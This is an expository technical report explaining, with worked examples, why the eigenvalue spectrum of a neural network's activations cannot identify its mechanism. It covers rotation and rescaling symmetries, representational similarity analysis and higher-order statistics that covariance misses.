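# Why the eigenvalue spectrum of a network's activations does not identify its mechanism

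## What an activation spectrum is, and what it would take to identify a mechanism

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that take in numbers and pass on numbers. For any one input, such as an image or a token (the word or word fragment that a language model reads at one step), a layer produces a vector with one number per unit, called the layer's activation. The activation spectrum summarizes the activations for many inputs as a list of variances, sorted from largest to smallest. The first is the variance along the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the largest variance along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. These variances are the eigenvalues of the activation covariance matrix.

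The spectrum is appealing partly because it requires no labels and no prior guess about what the network represents, and researchers can compute it for any layer of any network. They use it to follow training, to rank models and, more recently, to flag hallucinations. Some also read it as evidence of how a network works. Whether that reading is justified depends on how much information about the network the calculation preserves, so the calculation is worth doing once by hand.

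### Building the spectrum

To compute an activation spectrum, we record the activations of d units for N inputs in a table X with N rows and d columns. We subtract each column's mean so that every unit averages zero, then form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (N − 1) from the centred table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and its other entries are the covariances of each pair. The spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of C, the numbers λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Cv = λv. The vector v is a principal direction, and λ is the variance of the activations along it.

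A layer with two units might respond to five inputs with activations (7, 9), (1, 3), (5, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 6). The units average 4 and 6. Subtracting these means leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). For each unit, the squares add up to 20, and dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 5. The products of the two units' values add up to 9 + 9 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 16, so the covariance is 16/4 = 4. The covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it. Its eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 4² = 0, so they are 9 and 1. The larger belongs to the direction (1, 1), along which the two units rise and fall together, and the smaller to (1, −1), along which one rises as the other falls. The eigenvalues add up to 10, the total variance of the two units. The activation spectrum is the list of eigenvalues, (9, 1), and does not include the two directions.

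The formula does not specify which activations to use, so "the model's spectrum" always means the spectrum for a particular layer, set of inputs and sampling rule. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) treats every token in a batch as a separate sample and discards token order, whereas *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last token of each sequence. The number of samples also matters, because N centred activations yield at most N − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. A hundred activations therefore yield at most 99, even in a layer with several hundred units.

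### From a list to a single number

Most papers report a summary of the spectrum instead of the whole spectrum. The summary is usually some version of what Del Giudice (2020) describes as effective dimensionality, the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions that all have the same variance. The common summaries are easiest to compare on one short spectrum, such as 12, 6, 4, 3, which sums to 25.

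The participation ratio divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the ratio is 625 / (144 + 36 + 16 + 9) = 625 / 205, or about 3.05. When n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly n, which is also the matrix's rank. If one of those n eigenvalues shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a "softer" lower bound on the rank.

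Spectral entropy starts by scaling the eigenvalues to sum to one, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ, and then takes the Shannon entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The scaled values are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, and H is about 1.24. Its exponential, about 3.46, is one common definition of effective rank. Roy and Vetterli introduced the term in *The Effective Rank* for a real-valued extension of rank to use in signal processing.

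Some papers compute effective rank from the singular values of the activation table instead of the eigenvalues. For centred activations, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues up to a constant factor. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses singular values, and *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) does the same for a measure known as RankMe. Li and colleagues also report a "RankMe", but their formula uses the eigenvalues. On the short spectrum above, the singular-value version gives 3.86 instead of 3.46 because taking square roots makes the values more even.

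Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, place effective rank (in its eigenvalue form) and the participation ratio in one family, R_q = (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where a higher order q puts more weight on the largest eigenvalues. The limit q → 1 gives effective rank and q = 2 gives the participation ratio. Since R_q never rises with q, effective rank is always at least as large as the participation ratio, but the two can grow at quite different rates. When Jha and Reagen widened the feed-forward layers of small language models and trained them with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, the participation ratio on rare tokens grew roughly as width to the power 0.44 and effective rank as width to the power 0.62. On those fits, doubling the width raises the participation ratio by about 36 per cent and effective rank by about 54 per cent, though the fit for the participation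 ratio is fairly loose.

The power-law exponent measures how steeply the eigenvalues fall instead of counting dimensions. If the eigenvalue of rank i falls off as λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), a plot of log λᵢ against log i is a straight line with slope −α. To estimate α, researchers fit a least-squares line and reverse the sign of its slope. The eigenvalues 12, 6, 4 and 3 are 12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their exponent is exactly 1. If the last eigenvalue were 1 instead of 3, a fit to all four points would give 1.60, while a fit to the first three would still give 1.

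This sensitivity makes an exponent hard to interpret without its fitting range, because laboratories choose the range differently. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, pick the range that looks linear. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of the human visual cortex, uses ranks 10 to about 100 and gives the earlier ones more weight. Arputharaj and colleagues fit from rank 10 to nine tenths of the layer's width.

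### Mechanism, feature, superposition

In this report, a mechanism is the parts of a network that produce some behaviour, what each part computes, and how the parts connect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines the term in much the same way. It notes that researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges.

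A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space, with the activation extending further along that direction when the property is present. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal role, meaning that strengthening or suppressing it should change the related behaviour.

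Principal directions are always perpendicular, so a layer of d units has at most d of them. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. If so, the features cannot each have their own principal direction and eigenvalue. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would produce single units that respond to several unrelated concepts, and such units are common, but they can also arise when features do not outnumber units.

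### What identification requires

The term "identifiable" comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely under stated assumptions. Suppose a linear network passes an input x through one hidden unit with weight a, then to the output with weight b, so that the output is abx. Recording inputs and outputs reveals only the product ab. If the product is 6, the weights may be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and more recordings cannot distinguish these pairs because both give the same output for every input. Measuring the hidden unit's activation, ax, at one non-zero input would determine a, and therefore b.

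So an observation identifies a mechanism only if no rival mechanism yields the same observation, up to equivalences stated in advance. An investigator who cares only about the product ab can declare all pairs with the same product equivalent, and the input-output record then identifies that product. Renumbering the hidden units of a larger network is another harmless equivalence, since it leaves the parts and connections unchanged. But an investigator cannot find two rivals that fit and only then declare them equivalent. The investigator must also state the set of candidate mechanisms, because a narrow enough set makes almost anything identifiable.

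In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended identifiability from statistical parameters to explanations of networks. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but use different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute exclusive-or (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), which is small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and for each there were several consistent interpretations of what its units computed. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for each in more than one place in the network. To test a match, they changed an internal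 value and checked that the output changed as it should under the algorithm.

That test is demanding and uses access to individual units, which no covariance matrix provides, yet rival explanations still passed it. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it is enough that it predicts behaviour and allows people to control it.

### The chain from mechanism to number

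Running a mechanism on a chosen set of inputs produces a distribution of activations. The distribution has a covariance matrix, the matrix has a spectrum, and the effective rank that a paper reports is a summary of that spectrum. The table gives the size of each object for a layer with 768 units.

| Object | What it contains | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | parts, computations, connections | depends on the network |
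| Distribution of activations | how often each activation vector occurs | no fixed limit |
| Covariance matrix | variances and pairwise covariances | 295,296 |
| Activation spectrum | variances along the principal directions | 768 |
| Summary | participation ratio, effective rank or exponent | 1 |

The covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, or 295,296 when d = 768. The spectrum accounts for 768 of these, and the principal directions account for the other 294,528.

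A shorter description does not necessarily lose anything important, since the longer one may be redundant. But the distribution of activations determines the covariance matrix, which determines the spectrum, which determines every summary of the spectrum. Two mechanisms that give the same distribution must therefore agree on all the rest, while agreement on a later object does not guarantee agreement on an earlier one. For example, the spectra (4, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 0) have the same total variance, 6, and the same participation ratio, 36/18 = 2, but a layer with the first spectrum varies in three directions and a layer with the second varies in only two. Effective rank distinguishes this pair, at 2.38 against 2, but other pairs of different spectra have the same effective rank.

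### Description, prediction and production

Researchers use these numbers to make claims of quite different strength, often within one paper. The weakest claims only describe the shape of the activity. For example, Li and colleagues tracked effective rank and the power-law exponent through the training of two families of open language models, OLMo and Pythia. Effective rank collapsed early, then expanded two- to threefold, and then contracted again, while the training loss fell steadily. Researchers can check such a claim by repeating the measurement on the same kind of inputs.

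A predictive claim is that the number also correlates with some outcome. Arputharaj and colleagues tested this on 260 vision models and six image datasets, comparing each model's spectral summaries with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on its activations. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings agree. For RankMe, the correlation ranged from 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.46, depending on the dataset, while the power-law exponent had almost no predictive value.

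Their result for a cruder summary, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, shows that a correlation with accuracy may reflect the classifier used to measure it. On one dataset, the ratio's correlation with accuracy was 0.33 under a least-squares classifier and 0.04 under a nearest-neighbour one. They attribute most of the ratio's apparent predictive power to the numerical behaviour of the least-squares solver.

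The strongest claim is that this feature of the activity, or whatever the spectrum reflects, caused the outcome. Li and colleagues come close to this claim when they describe the late contraction as "enabling long-context understanding". So do passages in Ettori's thesis, *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), which holds that eigenvalue statistics can reveal whether a model is encoding "structured, causal information". Such a claim implies that different activity would have led to a different outcome, and supporting it requires an intervention or a good substitute for one.

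Li and colleagues report an intervention on a Pythia model with one billion parameters. Keeping only the top ten principal directions cut accuracy on a multiple-choice question set from 0.838 to 0.225, while removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 0.849. This is evidence that the model needs its low-variance directions for the task. But the experiment requires knowing the directions, which the list of eigenvalues does not contain.

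Earlier work had found that the networks best at recognising objects tended to have exponents near 1, as the mouse visual cortex does. Gerum and colleagues intervened on the spectrum by adding a penalty during training that pushed the exponent towards a chosen value. In small, densely connected networks that classified handwritten digits, exponents of around 2 to 3 gave the best accuracy, by a slight margin, and more resistance to images altered to cause errors. Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks that learn a task well may drift towards an exponent of 1 even though forcing the exponent to 1 does not improve a network. The exponent would then predict performance without causing it. The networks were small, and for convolutional networks the best exponent varied with the task and the measure of success. The penalty also changes the spectrum only by changing the weights, so a change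 in performance might come from something else that changed with the exponent.

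## Rotation: why eigenvalues do not say which directions or inputs carry what

Reducing the covariance matrix to its eigenvalue spectrum discards the principal directions. To see what else is lost, we can ask which changes to a layer's activations leave every eigenvalue unchanged.

### Rotating the activations

A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix with QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I. It keeps all lengths and angles, and the term covers reflections too. If X is the centred table of activations, with one row per input, then rotating every activation gives the table XQ. Its columns still average zero, and its covariance matrix is

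C′ = (XQ)ᵀ(XQ) / (N − 1) = QᵀCQ

Suppose that v is a principal direction of the original activations, so that Cv = λv. Then

C′(Qᵀv) = QᵀCQQᵀv = QᵀCv = λ(Qᵀv)

So Qᵀv is a principal direction of the rotated activations, with the same eigenvalue λ. This holds for all d principal directions, so the spectrum and every summary of it stay the same.

The two-unit layer from earlier had the spectrum (9, 1). A 45-degree rotation replaces the two units with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The centred activations become (3√2, 0), (−3√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (0, 0), and the covariance matrix is now diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. The spectrum is still (9, 1), but the two units, which were strongly correlated, are now uncorrelated.

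The proof does not require the rotations of different layers to be related, so a network that runs over many time steps could have a different rotation at each step and the same spectra throughout.

### Mixing the inputs

A rotation acts on the columns of the table, but the spectrum is also insensitive to changes in the rows. Two centred tables X and Y, each with N rows and d columns, have the same spectrum exactly when

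Y = PXQ

for some orthogonal N × N matrix P and some orthogonal d × d matrix Q.

If Y = PXQ, then YᵀY = QᵀXᵀPᵀPXQ = QᵀXᵀXQ because PᵀP = I, and the rotation proof then shows that Y has the same spectrum as X. The converse uses the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. Each singular value is √((N − 1)λ) for the corresponding eigenvalue λ, so a table Y with the same spectrum has a decomposition U₂SV₂ᵀ with the same S. Setting P = U₂Uᵀ and Q = VV₂ᵀ gives PXQ = U₂SV₂ᵀ = Y.

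The second half matters more for identification. If two layers have the same spectrum on N inputs, some pair P and Q turns the activations of one into those of the other, however different the networks are.

The matrix P replaces the activation for each input with a weighted combination of the activations for all inputs. When P acts alone, the covariance matrix does not change, so the principal directions stay the same as well as the eigenvalues. The simplest case is a shuffle, which reassigns the same activation vectors to different inputs. A shuffle preserves the covariance and every other statistic that does not depend on which input produced which activation.

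### An example with eigenvalues 4 and 1

Suppose that a layer with two units responds to five images as follows.

| Image | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | 2 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 1 |
| Blue square | −2 | −1 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 |

The squares in the first column add up to 16 and those in the second to 4. Dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives variances of 4 and 1, and the covariance is zero. The principal directions are therefore the axes of the two units, with eigenvalues 4 and 1.

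Two networks can have identical weights up to this layer, and therefore identical activations on every image, but use those activations differently. One outputs the sign of the first unit, which indicates colour, and the other outputs the sign of the second, which indicates shape. The shape network does not use the direction that carries four fifths of the variance. An analyst who assumed that the leading direction carries whatever the network uses would therefore be right about the colour network but wrong about the shape network.

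Swapping the activations for the red square and the blue circle does not change the covariance matrix, but the first unit now codes for shape and the second for colour. A network with this layer can still compute the same function as the original colour network by using the second unit for colour, a direction with a quarter of the variance.

Exchanging the red square and the blue square instead has a larger effect, because no linear readout can then separate the red images from the blue ones. Before the exchange, a single unit was enough. The red images now have activations (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the blue images have (−2, 1) and (2, −1). Each pair sums to zero, so any linear score w·h + c averages c over each pair and cannot be positive for both red images and negative for both blue ones. The exchange leaves every entry of the covariance matrix unchanged.

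### Rotations that later weights undo

Whether rotating a network's activations changes what the network does depends on the weights that follow. Suppose the next step multiplies an activation, written as a column vector h, by a weight matrix W. If a rotation Q changes h to Qh and the weights change to WQᵀ, the result is still WQᵀQh = Wh, so the function is preserved. This is a compensated rotation. If the weights stay the same, the rotation is uncompensated and the result is WQh, which usually changes the function. Both kinds of rotation preserve the spectrum of the activations.

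Rotating the layer in the example by 90 degrees moves colour to the second unit and shape to the first, up to a sign. The colour network still outputs colour if its readout is rotated too, but it outputs shape if the readout stays on the first unit. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1 in both cases.

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, allow compensated rotations. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every block multiplies this vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear operation, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Many models also apply RMSNorm between blocks, which rescales the vector to a standard length.

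Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the whole residual stream of such a network without changing its output. Multiplying the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into initial vectors, by Q rotates the stream at its start. RMSNorm preserves the rotation because rotating a vector does not change its length. At each block, multiplying the input matrix by Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so the nonlinear operation receives the same numbers as before. Multiplying the output matrix by Q then rotates the block's contribution to match the rest of the stream. Finally, multiplying the matrix that produces the next-token scores by Qᵀ undoes the rotation and restores the original output.

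RMSNorm often includes a learned scale for each unit. A rotation mixes the units, so the scales would no longer apply correctly, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they can be moved into the next input matrix beforehand. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average across units and so treats the direction in which all units are equal differently from the others. Ashkboos and colleagues convert these models to RMSNorm before rotating them, by building the subtraction into the preceding output matrices.

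Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models by rotating the stream onto its principal directions and deleting those with the least variance. With up to 25 per cent of their parameters removed, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99 per cent of their performance on zero-shot tasks, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90 per cent. A related method, *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), searches for a rotation that makes the weight matrices easy to compress.

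The spectrum of a 768-unit stream omits 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free numbers, exactly as many as an orthogonal matrix of that size has. It omits both the choice of axes and the alignment between activations and weights. Leaving out the axes is reasonable if the model could have used any others and behaved identically, because the choice is then arbitrary. But the alignment stays the same under a compensated rotation, which turns the weights and activations together, and it distinguishes the colour network from the shape network.

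### Why an elementwise nonlinearity leaves less freedom

The hidden layer inside a feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −2) into (1, 0). After the 45-degree rotation used above, the same two vectors are (0, 1.41) and (−0.71, 2.12), and ReLU turns them into (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.12). To undo the rotation, the next weight matrix would have to send both to (1, 0). No matrix can do that, because the second vector is 1.5 times the first, so any matrix's output for it is also 1.5 times the output for the first.

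*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) describes the freedom that remains with a nonlinearity σ. It identifies the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible A qualifies. With ReLU, A can only permute the units and multiply each by a positive factor, and with the sigmoid function it can only permute them. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates their general theorem that, for any function that is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points, A must be a permutation combined with a rescaling of individual units.

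They also tested the prediction on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed the weights feeding one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy clearly more than random combinations of renumbering and positive rescaling, which the later layers could in principle undo exactly.

The individual units in a ReLU layer are therefore not an arbitrary choice of axes. Earlier work on image networks found that single units correspond to recognisable concepts more often than random mixtures of units do. Godfrey and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared in layers with no ReLU after them, as their theory predicts. The spectrum does not show what single units do, because it is the same for the units as for any rotated mixture of them.

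### The same function with a different spectrum

Renumbering the units leaves the spectrum alone, but rescaling them does not. Multiply the incoming weights and bias of one ReLU unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Since ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z), the network's output is the same for every possible input. If the layer has two uncorrelated units of variance 1, its eigenvalues go from (1, 1) to (100, 1), and its participation ratio goes from 2 to

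(100 + 1)² / (100² + 1²) = 10,201 / 10,001 ≈ 1.02

The eigenvalue form of effective rank falls from 2 to 1.06. By either measure, the layer seems to have collapsed onto a single direction, but the network behaves exactly as before.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses this rescaling along with other changes that preserve the function of a ReLU network. One duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Another adds a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its activity doesn't affect the network's output. The table applies each change to the same two-unit layer and assumes that the added unit has variance 1 and no correlation with the others.

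| Change to the layer | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Scale one unit by 10 | 100, 1 | 1.02 |
| Duplicate one unit | 2, 1, 0 | 1.8 |
| Add an unused unit | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

When the next step is purely linear, the activations can be transformed by more than rotations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) uses the fact that any invertible matrix D can transform them without changing the network's function, provided that the next weights W become WD⁻¹. If the activations vary in every direction, D can whiten them, which makes the covariance matrix the identity and so sets every eigenvalue to 1. Rescaling each axis can then produce any list of positive eigenvalues, so the function does not constrain the spectrum of such a layer.

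Cain inserted such transformations into two small trained image classifiers and compared their activations across images. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the predictions did not change, but the cosine similarity between two activations (the cosine of the angle between them) shifted by 0.13 on average. The lists of an image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in the two lists) of 0.72, which means that one or two of the ten were typically replaced. Cain describes this as 28 per cent of neighbours changing, but that figure is a share of the combined list. The overlap was almost the same in a convolutional network.

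These experiments show that the geometry can change while the function stays fixed, but the altered model has an extra linear step between its hidden layer and its classifier. The earlier weights cannot in general absorb that step when a ReLU separates them from it, for the reason Godfrey and colleagues give. Within a fixed ReLU architecture, rescaling single units is the safer example of such a change.

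### How noise in the weights restores a link

Training might favour one kind of solution among equivalent weights, rather than producing arbitrary variations such as a unit scaled by 10. If so, the spectrum could depend on the function after all. Braun and colleagues examined this possibility in a two-layer linear network that computes W₂W₁x, which is simple enough to give exact answers.

Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, preserves the output and changes the hidden activations. One analysis derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that minimises the training error. In most of these solutions, the hidden activations are almost unconstrained. For a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, one optimal solution had hidden activations that formed the shape of an elephant.

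They then asked which useful properties would rule such solutions out. Low error on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. The network with one hidden unit and output abx, where ab = 6, shows why. Noise in x reaches the output multiplied by 6, whatever the two weights are, so it gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. Now let a and b each have an independent random error with variance s², and let x have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error in the output is

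s²(a² + b²) + s⁴

The weights 1 and 6 give a² + b² = 37, and the weights 2 and 3 give 13. The smallest possible value is 12, when a and b both equal √6 or both equal −√6. The variance of the hidden unit is a², so the most robust network must have a hidden variance of 6.

In the general case, noise in the weights makes the expected loss grow with the squared size of the hidden activations plus the squared size of the readout weights. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same hidden activations on the training data, up to a rotation, so the data and the task determine the activation spectrum.

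Even when robustness makes the hidden spectrum a consequence of the task, an observer cannot recover the task from the spectrum alone. The network that computes −6x most robustly has weights √6 and −√6, and its hidden variance is 6, the same as for 6x. In the formulas that Braun and colleagues derive for their most constrained solutions, the similarities between hidden activations do not depend on the factor that describes the output side of the task. Two tasks that differ only by a rotation of their outputs therefore lead to the same hidden spectrum.

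Simulations suggest that some of this carries over to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then applied the function-preserving changes. With noise in the weights, the networks with rescaled, duplicated or unused units lost accuracy faster than the originals. Noise in the inputs did not produce this difference. The analysis deliberately leaves open whether ordinary training reaches the robust solutions. Braun and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with the view that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards solutions with small weights.

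### What a full table of similarities adds

Some researchers use a representational similarity matrix, which contains much more information than the spectrum. It is the N × N table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. For centred activations this table is XXᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so it determines the spectrum. It also depends on which input produces which activations. In the earlier example, exchanging the activations of the red and blue squares changes the dot product between the red circle and the red square from 3 to −5.

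Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, use a classical theorem to show that two sets of activations have the same similarity table exactly when one is a rotation of the other. The spectrum leaves both matrices P and Q open, while the table leaves only Q open. Similarity tables can still mislead in both directions, so the spectrum's failure to identify the mechanism is not just a result of discarding this additional information.

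Different mechanisms can have nearly the same table. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, examined the common practice of correlating two systems' tables and treating a high correlation as evidence of similar processing. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained a second classifier of the same design on copies of the photographs, each with one added pixel whose position revealed the category. They placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the first network's activations also had pixels far apart in the image.

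On images with the pixel, the two networks' tables correlated almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. Yet the second network relied only on the pixel and performed near chance without it. When the pixels' positions did not follow the first network's geometry, the correlation was much lower, although the network still relied only on the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' similarity table as well as a network trained on natural images did.

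These confounds are artificial, since the experimenters chose each position to reproduce a known table. Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural datasets can have the same effect because their categories form hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from ships in all three, so networks that depend on different properties may still produce similar tables. In their experiments, removing the pixel made the tables dissimilar, which suggests that comparing systems on inputs that separate the candidate properties can expose a false match.

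Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the opposite error is also possible, because networks that do the same job can have different similarity tables. Their simplest case has four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly for every φ. For four test directions, also 90 degrees apart, the similarity between neighbours is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and one half when φ is 45 degrees.

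If the inputs cover the circle evenly, changing φ only reassigns the same activations to different directions, as in the shuffling example, so the spectrum stays fixed. If the inputs are just the four test directions, the three eigenvalues that can be nonzero are proportional to 1, 1 and 1 − 2 sin φ cos φ. The participation ratio is 3 when φ is 0 and 2 when φ is 45 degrees. An analyst who tested only those four directions would find one network three-dimensional and the other two-dimensional, though both represent the same circle equally well.

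The effect also appeared in networks that learned their own representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character and estimated each network's offset. Among the networks with 15 active units, the offset correlated with the similarity between two test images (0.76) but not with the reconstruction error (0.03).

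In the circle model, more units make the problem smaller. If each unit keeps responding to half the circle, the normalised similarity varies over a range of (2/n) tan(π/n) for n units, where n is a multiple of four. This range is 0.5 for four units and about 0.004 for forty. The problem can still occur in large layers, because training sometimes aligned many units or silenced them, leaving the equivalent of four. The equivalence also depends on the task treating all orientations alike. If an upright character means something different from the same character on its side, the offset can affect how well the network performs, and a difference between the tables may then reflect a difference in function.

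## Second-order statistics: what even the full covariance leaves out

The eigenvalues and principal directions together determine the full covariance matrix, which is the sum of λvvᵀ over all directions v, where λ is the eigenvalue for v. But each entry of that matrix is an average involving only one or two units. These averages and the means make up the layer's second-order statistics, and a relation among three units can leave all of them unchanged.

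### A computation that the covariance misses

Suppose two layers have three units each, and every unit is either +1 or −1. In the first layer, the units are independent coin flips. In the second, only the first two are, and the third is their product. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, the product is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two flips. The second layer has only four possible activations, all equally likely.

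| First unit | Second unit | Third unit (product) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each column averages 0 and its squares average 1. Multiplying any two columns, row by row, gives two 1s and two −1s, which also average 0. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, exactly as it is for three independent flips. The principal directions can't distinguish the two cases either, because every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix.

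The average of the product of all three units, a third-order moment, is 0 for the independent flips and 1 for the XOR layer, so it distinguishes them. If the third unit equals the product of the other two with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise, this moment is 2p − 1 and the covariance is still the identity. Varying p therefore gives a continuum of layers with the same covariance matrix. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* makes the more general point that infinitely many models fit any given set of pairwise correlations.

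Three independent flips have an entropy of 3 bits and the XOR layer has 2, so the covariance misses 1 bit of dependence among the layer's units. Schneidman, Still and colleagues, in *Network information and connected correlations*, split such totals into contributions from pairs, triples and larger groups. For three units, the triple's contribution is the largest entropy possible given the joint distribution of every pair, minus the actual entropy. In the XOR layer every pair is independent, so that maximum is 3 bits and the triple contributes the whole bit.

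Second-order statistics reveal far more about some other gates. Suppose the third unit computes AND, with +1 meaning "true" this time, so that it is +1 only when both inputs are. Its covariance with each input is then 1/2, and the eigenvalues are about 1.59, 1 and 0.16. For three two-valued units, the means and covariances leave only the average product of all three undetermined. For the AND gate, any value of that average other than the true one would require a negative probability. The means and covariances therefore determine the entire distribution, and Schneidman and colleagues find no third-order share for AND. However, an OR gate has the same covariance matrix, and only the mean of the third unit, 1/2 instead of −1/2, distinguishes it from the AND gate. The spectrum does not include the mean, so it is the same for both gates.

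XOR's output has zero covariance with each input only when the inputs are balanced. If each input is +1 three quarters of the time, its mean is 0.5, and its covariance with the product is 0.5 − 0.5³ = 0.375. An analyst who can choose the inputs can therefore detect the gate by skewing them. Errors in the gate can also produce covariance, even with balanced inputs. If the gate gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time when both inputs are −1, and never otherwise, the output's covariance with each input is 0.1, whereas it would be zero if the gate worked properly.

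A pairwise correlation can also come from gates that are not pairwise. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models of biological networks* (2015) describes a network of XOR gates in which most of the gates look like copies. If we add a fourth unit to the layer above and have it compute the XOR of the second and third, its value is s₂ × s₁s₂ = s₁, so it always equals the first unit and their correlation is 1. A direct wire from the first unit to the fourth would produce the same activations.

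Even the third-order moment does not determine the direction of the computation. If s₃ = s₁s₂, then s₁ = s₂s₃ as well, so any of the three units could be the output.

Higher-order moments are also harder to measure. A layer with 768 units has 75,792,640 distinct third-order moments, about 257 times the number of its variances and covariances. Rare large values also have a greater effect on the averages of higher powers. Among 1,000 activations with variance 1, a single value of 10 adds 0.1 to the average square and 10 to the average fourth power. The average fourth power of a standard normal distribution is 3.

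### Circles, squares and grid cells

The full covariance does not determine the shape that a set of activations forms. For example, the activations of three two-unit layers can form very different shapes even though each layer's covariance matrix is the identity. In the first layer, the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius √2. In the second, they fall only on the four corners (±1, ±1) of a square, equally often. In the third, they form a round cloud, because each unit independently follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1.

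| Activations | Eigenvalues | Intrinsic dimension | Average fourth power of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Corners of a square | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian cloud | 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The participation ratio is 2 for all three shapes, although a single angle locates any point on the circle and the corners are isolated points. Third-order moments are zero for all three, and the differences first appear at the fourth order.

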